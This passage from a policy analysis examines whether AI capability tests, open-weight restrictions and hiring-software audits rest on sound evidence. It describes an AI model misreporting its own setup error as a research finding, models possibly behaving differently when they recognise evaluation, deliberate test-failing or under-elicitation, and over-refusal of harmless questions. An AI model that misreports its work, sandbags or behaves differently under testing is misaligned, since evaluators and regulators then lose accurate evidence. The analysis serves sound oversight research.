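Combining many benchmarks into one score reduces the effect of each one's flaws, but it can hide the ability a regulator cares about. Lee broke down Epoch AI's general capabilities index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Epoch has since revised the index, but the point still holds. The overall ranking would have directed a regulator worried about hacking to Astra, when the software engineering score, which was higher for Fable,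 is probably more informative about that risk.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by improving its instructions, giving it tools or letting it reason for longer. If testers do this badly, they will report that a model lacks an ability when it only needed more help. Shevlane and colleagues cite the early example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which had been available for many months before researchers showed that it did much better on some problems when prompted to reason step by step. Any test from those months would have understated what the model could do.

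Newer models' scores also depend on how testers set them up. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models simple questions at different levels of reasoning effort. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% at high effort and 55.1% at low effort, on a measure that requires the model to be right every time. On questions about images, the same change made a difference of only 3 points. Testers who use low reasoning effort can therefore greatly underestimate a model's ability in some subjects but not others, and they can't tell in advance which subjects will be affected.

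Mistakes in setting up a test are easy to make and easy to misread as limits on what a model can do. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked AI models to do research tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the other models' output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Human testers can make the same mistake, which makes the model look safe when the test is for a dangerous ability.

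### How small samples hide abilities and failures

Even a valid test with good elicitation can miss something rare. If a model succeeds at a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that testers see no success in $n$ attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of system on 1% of its attempts. Testers who try 50 times have a 61% chance of never succeeding ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$), while an attacker who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of getting in at least once. Bean and colleagues cite a real example, an evaluation in which Phuong and colleagues repeated the trials. They found that a model's best results came from answers it rarely gave, so it could do the tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any one try.

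The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. If a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful test requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). A million harmful requests after release could then produce up to 3,000 harmful answers.

The calculation assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, but the study by Kelly and colleagues suggests that small differences in wording can matter a lot. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. A model passes a group only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

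The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they passed only 85.8% of the groups. Models that look similar on the first measure can be far apart on the second:

| Model | Correct on a single try | Groups passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

About 4 points of the gap between these two models' pass rates come from Claude Opus 5.5 refusing harmless questions, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures. Most of the rest comes from compounding, because a single error in a group of 16 fails the whole group. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would pass only about 70% of the groups ($0.978^{16}$), but it does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions.

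Failures are easy to miss when they are concentrated in one variant of a question. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 72% of all answers to it were wrong, compared with about 3% for the other three variants. A tester who had written only one of those three would have concluded that models handle this kind of question well.

Kelly and colleagues did not test dangerous abilities, and their error rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because they kept only questions that at least one model had failed. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. Individual human testers also made mistakes, getting 90.8% of the original questions right. The lesson for safety testing is that one average score can't tell a regulator both whether a model *ever* succeeds at something an attacker can try repeatedly, such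 as breaking into a computer, and whether a safeguard *always* works.

### Whether results carry over to real use

In its experiment, Epoch AI also tested how well benchmark scores predict performance at real work. It gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. According to Hong and colleagues, if an employee had submitted any of those outputs, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

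A follow-up a month later compared two models that roughly tie at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the criteria, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The tasks come from one research organisation, and grading a graphic or a research plan requires subjective judgement. Even with these limitations, a 17-point gap between models with almost the same index score is large enough to take seriously.

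Benchmarks that overstate how useful a model is in an office may also overstate how useful it is to a criminal, so these results might mean that tests exaggerate danger. That inference is uncertain because employers and criminals need different things. Epoch wanted work it could publish without corrections, whereas a hacker may not mind if nine out of ten attempts fail.

Any allowance for this gap between benchmark scores and practical performance also goes out of date quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional did. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for the best model, up from 2.5% when the index began in October 2025. By November, Anthropic had reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A regulator who concluded from 2025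 models that high benchmark scores mean little in practice would have been badly wrong a year later.

Shevlane and colleagues say that developers cannot anticipate, before release, everything users will do with a model, and recommend designing new tests based on what developers observe in use. Developers have begun to do this. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test of whether the model respects its users' intentions, based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This is a sensible way to improve tests, but it means developers first learn of a problem from an incident.

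All this evidence about dangerous abilities is indirect. Direct evidence would come from comparing what developers concluded from tests before release with what people then did with the model, but few researchers have the data to do that.

### The measurement trap

The fourth assumption is the hardest to check from outside. According to *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026), frontier models can sometimes recognise that they are being evaluated, and may then behave differently than they do in ordinary use. The paper doesn't estimate how often this changes a result. Where it does, repeating the test won't help, because every run has the same bias.

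They treat this as part of a wider problem they call the measurement trap, in which a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy in 1975, and the idea is now known as Goodhart's law. Their clearest example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected when a car was being tested for emissions and changed how the engine ran until the test was over. The cars met the standard during the test but did not fulfil its purpose on the road.

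Test scores can become misleading even when AI developers don't cheat. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that questions from several standard benchmarks had accidentally ended up in the training data. A higher score may then mean only that the model has seen the questions. Gasser and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for AI than for schools or car makers because benchmarks directly shape what a model learns to do, without a person having to study the test and work out how to beat it.

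This claim doesn't hold for every test, because a developer can't train on questions it doesn't have. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private for this reason, and Shevlane and colleagues recommend the same for safety tests.

High scores on ordinary benchmarks attract customers, so companies want them. But a high score on a test for dangerous abilities may delay a release or require expensive safeguards, which gives a company a reason to prefer a low one. It could get a low score by training the model to fail that particular test, or by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities during testing.

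Selection can produce the same result even if nobody intends it. Suppose a test misses 20% of dangerous models. A developer whose model fails makes some changes and tests it again, up to five versions in all. If the changes don't reduce the danger and the results are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous version passes is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

A test that catches four out of five dangerous models would let this developer release a dangerous one about two-thirds of the time. The actual figure would be lower because the results would be correlated, and some changes would make the model safer. But a regulator who sees only the final pass can't tell whether the model became safer or passed by chance, so developers should have to report how many versions they tested.

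Gasser and colleagues want regulators to examine the tests as well as the models. Each major test would expire unless reviewers confirmed that it still measures what it was meant to measure, and several evaluators with different incentives would run tests side by side. Reviewers would look for warning signs such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, or benchmark gains with no matching improvement in use. This is good advice, but it rests on the untested assumption that reviewers would notice a failing test in time. The essay's main precedent is a US rule under which makers of AI medical devices must plan in advance how they will validate changes. The essay describes this procedure but gives no results from it.

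### What an imperfect test can still rule out

Defenders of testing can accept most of these criticisms. Gasser and colleagues themselves say that the trap makes measurement unstable, not useless, and Shevlane and colleagues never claimed that tests would catch everything. Defenders can also point out that a model that breaks into a realistic practice network has the ability to do so, whatever doubts there are about elicitation or sample size. Finding a dangerous ability is therefore a solid reason to delay a release, even if failing to find one is weak evidence of safety.

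Passing a test is also some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 new models have the ability, and that a test catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Then 40 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones pass, so the chance that a model has the ability falls from 20% before the test to about 5% after a pass. If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, the chance falls only to about 14%. How much testing helps depends almost entirely on the catch rate, which no developer appears to have measured for its own tests.

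The alternatives are also weak. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and abilities have often arrived sooner than experts expected. Regulators who wait for incidents can act only after someone has been harmed. Shevlane and colleagues mention more theoretical methods, such as analysing what a training process rewards, but they consider evaluation one of the main tools.

This defence was stronger in 2023 than it is now. When models failed even the easy parts of a dangerous task, testers could be fairly confident that the whole task was out of reach, and small errors in the test didn't matter. That margin has gone in some areas. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a security benchmark, and OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark can't measure anything higher. Such a result can't rule out hacking ability or show how far the model's ability exceeds the benchmark.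 The decision to release then depends on whether the safeguards work and how the model tends to behave. Tests of safeguards and behaviour have to show that something *never* goes wrong, and it matters most for these tests whether the model behaves the same way in use.

### Registering predictions before release

Developers could find out how much their tests are worth by writing down what the results imply and checking later. Before each release, the developer and an outside evaluator would each register about ten predictions with a regulator, as probabilities. For example:

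- In a random sample of harmful requests during the first six months, the model will comply with more than 0.5% (probability 15%).
- Investigators will link the model to at least one serious computer intrusion within a year (probability 30%).
- Within a year, outside researchers will demonstrate a dangerous ability that the developer's report ruled out (probability 10%).

The predictions should cover events that are common enough to score. Researchers could not use a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand releases to check the tests for decades, so they have to predict less serious events that may precede one. Each prediction should also assume the safeguards the developer plans to use. Otherwise, a test that correctly identified a danger would look wrong if the developer then prevented the harm.

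A standard way to grade such predictions is the Brier score,

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score means little without a comparison, because anyone can do well by predicting that rare events won't happen. So a second group of forecasters should answer the same questions knowing only the model's training compute, its price, its planned safeguards and the record of its predecessors. A third group should get the same information plus the test results. If the third group does no better than the second, the tests add nothing to what regulators could have guessed, and passing them shouldn't be a condition of release. The result may well differ by subject. If, for example, tests improve predictions about hacking but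 not about manipulation, regulators should rely on them only for hacking.

With 12 models a year and ten predictions each, the first year would produce 120 results. Predictions about the same model tend to fail together, so it would probably take two or three years to detect anything but a large difference. Evaluators should also retest every model a year after release with the best tools and prompts then available and count the abilities that the original tests missed. This would give the first estimate of the catch rate, without waiting for anyone to cause harm.

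The main obstacle is that companies rarely share data on how their models are used. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release is underdeveloped and lacks validated methods and even common terms. The EU's AI Office could start by requiring the providers it already supervises to register predictions and let an independent auditor grade a random sample of use. Companies confident in their tests could start voluntarily, since registering a prediction costs almost nothing.

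## Restricting open-weight models to prevent misuse

A developer that offers a model only through its own service can usually block certain requests or withdraw the model if it finds a dangerous ability after release. It can't do either with an open-weight model, because anyone can download, copy and modify the weights (the numbers the model learned in training). Some researchers therefore want developers to keep the weights of the most capable models private.

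Restricting open-weight models to prevent misuse relies on the empirical assumption that downloadable models give wrongdoers substantial new ability to cause harm. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) argues that the risks of open release may outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models, and that developers should not release the weights of such models, at least initially.

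Opponents of restrictions also make two empirical assumptions: that open-weight models add little to what wrongdoers can already do, and that openness improves security because more people can look for flaws. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) provide much of the argument for this side in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, but they conclude only that research was insufficient to establish the added risk. Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, makes both assumptions. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) argues that the release adds no risk beyond what already exists, and that researchers can make open models safer by inspecting and attacking them.

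### What changes when a developer releases the weights

Both sides agree that release is irreversible. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that developers can't monitor how people use a downloaded model, and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked five cases of scientists using its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The developer of an open-weight model would probably never have learned of such cases.

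But closed models can be misused too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to leading models of mid-2025, most of them closed, and 89.6% of these novices reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the safeguards. Weaker safeguards on closed models leave a wrongdoer with less to gain from downloading an open one instead.

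The case for openness also rests partly on empirical claims. Kapoor and colleagues list wider control over how models behave, more innovation, faster science, greater transparency and less market concentration as benefits. They qualify several of these, noting for example that some research needs the training data as well as the weights, and that open models are unlikely to reduce concentration among chip makers. They show that outsiders need weights for several kinds of safety research, but not how many flaws this research has fixed, so the claim that openness improves security has only indirect support.

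### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues divided the analysis of each kind of misuse into six steps and checked how fully seven earlier studies had followed them. The studies covered fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, biological weapons and sexual images.

| Step | What the analyst should do | Studies that did so at least partly |
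|---|---|---|
| Threat | Describe who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | 7 of 7 |
| Existing risk | Describe the danger without open models | 5 of 7 |
| Existing defences | Describe what already protects people | 4 of 7 |
| Marginal risk | Give evidence of what open models add | 3 of 7 |
| New defences | Judge how easily society could counter the added risk | 6 of 7 |
| Uncertainty | State the assumptions behind the analysis | 3 of 7 |

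Only one study fully completed every step. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks was one of four analyses that contained no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

They then applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because people had already used open models to make large numbers of these images, the models could run on a phone, and earlier tools such as Photoshop took more skill. The marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws was low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too.

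The second answer was reasonable in February 2024, when they knew of no evidence that attackers had used open models successfully in this way, but it now needs checking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. This is direct evidence of a dangerous ability, but showing marginal risk would also require a comparison with what attackers could do using closed models or their own skills. The result still weakens the assumption that defenders will stay ahead.

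### Choosing what to compare a model with

The framework lets analysts choose the baseline, and that choice can determine the conclusion. Reflection AI compared Beam with other open-weight models and concluded that Beam made no material difference. This comparison makes sense for a single developer, because withholding Beam would achieve little if criminals could download an equally capable model.

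Comparing a new model only with those already available is a poor guide to a policy that covers every developer. Suppose ten models are released one after another, and each raises a wrongdoer's chance of success by 10% over the one before. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the chance would have grown 2.6-fold ($1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$). A government considering a general restriction should also compare new models with a baseline of internet access alone.

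### Early trials of planning on paper

Biology has the best evidence on marginal risk because researchers have run controlled trials of "uplift", or how much a model adds to people's abilities. In the first trials, participants wrote plans, which experts then graded.

In a study published in early 2024, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 64% of the time.

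OpenAI published a larger study in the same period, with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, a model from 2023. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Kapoor and colleagues cited both studies as evidence that language models did not significantly increase access to dangerous information. That was a fair summary, but samples this small can easily miss a real effect.

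Company trials in 2025 found larger effects. Gupta and colleagues report that people with access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the comparison group. Zhang and colleagues note that such trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so the true effect could have been much smaller or larger. Anthropic nevertheless took the result into account when it put the model under stricter safeguards.

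### Answers on a screen and work in a laboratory

Two independent trials published in February 2026 tested models of roughly the same age as Claude Opus 4, and reached very different results.

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices, who spent up to 13 hours on each of the hardest tasks. All the tasks were done on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as a comparison group that could search the internet but not use AI. The team had scores from experts using only the internet for four sets of questions, and novices with AI beat those experts on three of them.

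*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies, such as the Los Alamos National Laboratory pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had at most ten participants. The novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 and attempted harmless tasks that model the work of making a virus. The team randomly gave 77 of them internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 internet access alone. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

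In a study by Hong and colleagues, four people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without it. The researchers had registered this outcome measure in advance. They later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated a modest benefit from AI.

| Trial | Outcome | Success with AI relative to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | 4.16 | 2.63 to 6.87 |
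| Hong and colleagues, registered outcome | Completing the main laboratory sequence | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues, later analysis | Completing a typical laboratory task | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from such different designs, but the two trials can both be right. A novice with an accurate answer may still lack the manual skill to carry it out or the experience to notice when something has gone wrong, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. High scores on written tests therefore probably overstated how much the AI of 2025 helped novices in the laboratory.

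The laboratory result is also much less certain than "no significant difference" suggests. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for the registered outcome includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling. People with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored.

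### Why a null result on an old model expires

A reanalysis of the laboratory trial suggests that its result isn't fully explained by the need for hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. People who expected no uplift could offer that explanation, and if it were complete, the result would also apply to better models.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, the notebooks showed that only 29 people in the AI group had started with a plan that could work, although the original records suggested that 56 had chosen the right materials. Twelve finished, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The lower rate had made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

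The trial's models often gave wrong advice at the planning stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Newer models also cope better with badly worded questions, which novices tend to ask. The old result therefore can't rule out a large effect from current models, though a new trial might not find one. The 29 people with workable plans may have been more capable than the others, so better advice might not have raised everyone else's success rate to 41%.

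A finding that downloadable models give people a dangerous ability stays true for longer than a finding that they don't. Copies already downloaded will still provide that ability next year, unless society finds a defence. The finding that they don't holds only until someone releases a better model or people learn to use the existing ones better.

### Trials published since the laboratory trial

The largest planning trial so far supports opponents of restriction, at least in biology. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. Some used a model that Amazon had not yet released, while the comparison group used a search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The model gave "material uplift" only for radiological attacks, and after Amazon added safeguards, it no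 longer exceeded the limit on a retest.

The trial used a strict definition of material uplift. The model had to improve a score by at least 10% of the scale, and by a statistically significant amount, both for people who wrote a new plan and for people who revised an old one. A large improvement for only one group would not have counted. Amazon's remedy also included better content moderation, which wouldn't prevent misuse of an open-weight model because users can run it without moderation.

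Reflection AI's own trial is much weaker evidence. The company gave ten people Beam and ten people Kimi K3, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot AI, and asked them to write a plan involving a dangerous virus. The trial had no internet-only group. The average score was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure how much either model helped. Of the 20 novices, 17 scored zero, which suggests that most fail even with help. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection AI treats this score as an outlier, but it may be the most important result in a study of misuse, because a single capable attacker could do great harm.

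### People whom the trials leave out

Nearly all participants in these trials were novices, and other people may gain more from a model. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, organised groups can pool their skills to make better use of information, and insiders can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. States may gain proportionally less because they already have experts, but a small improvement by a state could matter more.

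It is also uncertain how much a given uplift would increase actual harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. This estimate is useful for judging how much is at stake, but it is an opinion about how ability leads to harm, on which the trials provide no data.

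### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general capabilities index. Its earlier estimate was three months. If open-weight models were years behind, a restriction could keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for a long time.

The measured lag between open models and the frontier depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Public benchmarks may therefore make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. Estimates of the trend also disagree. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the lag peaked at almost ten months in December 2024, whereas *How far behind are open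 models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025.

Even the longest of these current estimates is under a year. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. By then, open-weight models of similar general ability were probably available. A restriction would therefore have to start before researchers could finish a trial of the model in question.

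A short lag also affects which countries would have to join a restriction. Some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%) and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%). If only the United States restricted open release, people could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro. The restriction might keep the most advanced abilities out of open models for some months, which could be worthwhile if defenders used the time. It would achieve much less against abilities that open models already have.

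### Removing hazardous training material

Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data before they publish its weights, which is a middle option between full release and no release. Users can often train a model to stop refusing requests, but teaching it dangerous knowledge it never learned should be harder.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried to prevent misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the gain over the previous model ($9.5/57.5 \approx 17\%$).

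Most of the model's hacking ability probably came from its general programming skill, which Moonshot did not want to remove. The method may work better for specialised knowledge that ordinary users don't need, as in parts of biology. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights. Moonshot has since released them, so outside researchers can now measure how much further training it takes to restore the lost ability. If a few hours of training are enough, removing the material gives little protection against a determined attacker.

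### Repeated trials with an internet-only group

The best test of the two sides' claims would repeat the laboratory trial with current models. It should randomly assign novices to at least three groups:

- internet only
- internet plus the best open-weight model from a year earlier
- internet plus the newest open-weight model.

Comparing the newest model with the internet alone would show how much open models now help in total. Comparing it with the older model would show how much help a year of further releases has added, which a restriction on new models could have prevented. A fourth group could use a closed model with its normal safeguards, to test whether those safeguards make a difference.

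The researchers should register the main outcome before the trial starts, along with the uplift that would justify a restriction. Otherwise, supporters can cite any step on which the AI group did better, and opponents can cite any difference that wasn't significant. The outcome should also be easier to reach than completing the whole sequence, so that the trial needs fewer people. If about 7% of the internet-only group completed the sequence, as in 2025, detecting a doubling would take about 320 people per group (with 80% power). If half of that group could reach the chosen outcome, detecting a rise to 65% would take about 170 per group.

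Such trials are slow and expensive. According to METR (2026), the 2025 trial cost \$1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Governments could share the cost and run one trial a year. Between trials, shorter computer-based studies could show whether a new model has improved enough to bring the next trial forward. Automated benchmarks can't show this on their own because many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, as Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*.

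Ethics will always limit what these trials can measure. Researchers can't teach people to make a weapon or let them carry out an attack plan, so they have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Volunteers without malicious intent may also try less hard than a real attacker. In the 2025 trial, an ethics board approved the protocol, and outside experts in virology, biosecurity and national security assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. Future trials will need the same review, and researchers may have to give some results only to governments. If a trial found a large uplift, wrongdoers could learn from the published results which models to download, and nobody could recall the copies.

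## Requiring bias audits of hiring software

Many employers use software to score, rank or reject job applicants, and this software can disadvantage women or racial minorities without anyone intending it. A common remedy is to make employers hire an independent auditor and publish the results. This relies on the empirical assumption that published audits lead companies to find and reduce discrimination.

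New York City was the first place to require bias audits of hiring software, and it has enforced the requirement since July 2023. Researchers have learned a good deal about how employers responded, but almost nothing about whether discrimination fell.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. Before using one, an employer must do the following:

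- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias, and repeat the audit every year
- publish a summary of the results on its website
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and what the tool will assess.

The fine is up to \$500 for a first violation and up to \$1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer or the software vendor, but one of them normally chooses and pays the auditor. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

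Whether the law covers hiring software depends on how the employer chooses to use it. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight therefore doesn't need an audit, but a competitor that uses the same software and gives the score slightly more weight does.

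### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often people from different groups get through:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of a group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If the software selects 60 of 200 men and 40 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio for women is $20/30 \approx 0.67$. Auditors calculate ratios for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Black women. They don't have to check for discrimination by age or disability.

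US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that employers don't have to take any specific action based on an audit's results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

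A low ratio can also be partly due to chance. In the example above, the 95% interval around 0.67 runs from about 0.47 to 0.94. In small groups, a single applicant can change the result. The city's worked example includes 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. The software selected seven of them, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids this problem but also removes the smallest minorities from the audit.

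Even a precise ratio doesn't measure discrimination directly. If the women who applied were better qualified than the men, software that selected both at the same rate would get a perfect score of 1 while holding women to a higher standard.

### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a violation

In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 18 of the employers had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with job openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

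These numbers don't show that most employers broke the law. If the students found no report, the employer might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover it, or might have put the report where they couldn't find it. Employers can also send notices by email, which the students wouldn't have received because they didn't apply for any jobs. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders who count the employers that comply still can't tell how many of the others broke the law, because they don't know which employers it covers.

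The team also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and some of them may well be right. The sample leans towards professional jobs because most of it came from a list of employers that hire Cornell graduates.

There is some evidence that employers hid bad results. In a related set of interviews, several auditors said clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to publish them. Wright and colleagues suggest as a reason that a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue the employer. They put the maximum fine for not publishing at \$547,500 a year. If an employer thought it had a 5% chance of being caught, the expected cost would be at most about \$27,000 a year, which is probably less than the cost of defending one discrimination lawsuit.

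### What the published audits contain

The largest study of the audits themselves is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The team spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, since one report can cover several tools or types of job. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

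In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons involving race or ethnicity, and none from comparing men with women overall. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were below 0.8 in the reports from 2023. Most of the apparent disagreement between the two findings comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for combinations. If each had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. One low ratio in an audit is therefore weak evidence of discrimination.

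Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the software selected $s$, and another $x$ applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in this range:

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

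The two ends come from assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to the group, and that the software rejected all of them (the low end) or selected all of them (the high end). Suppose the earlier example also had 50 applicants of unknown sex. The women's selection rate could then be anywhere from 16% (40 of 250) to 36% (90 of 250). If the men's rate stayed at 30%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

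Under this method, 70% of the ratios in the real audits could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants of unknown background had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%. That is still high enough that a published ratio above 0.8 isn't very reassuring if a lot of data is missing.

Other faults make it hard to tell what an audit says about a particular employer:

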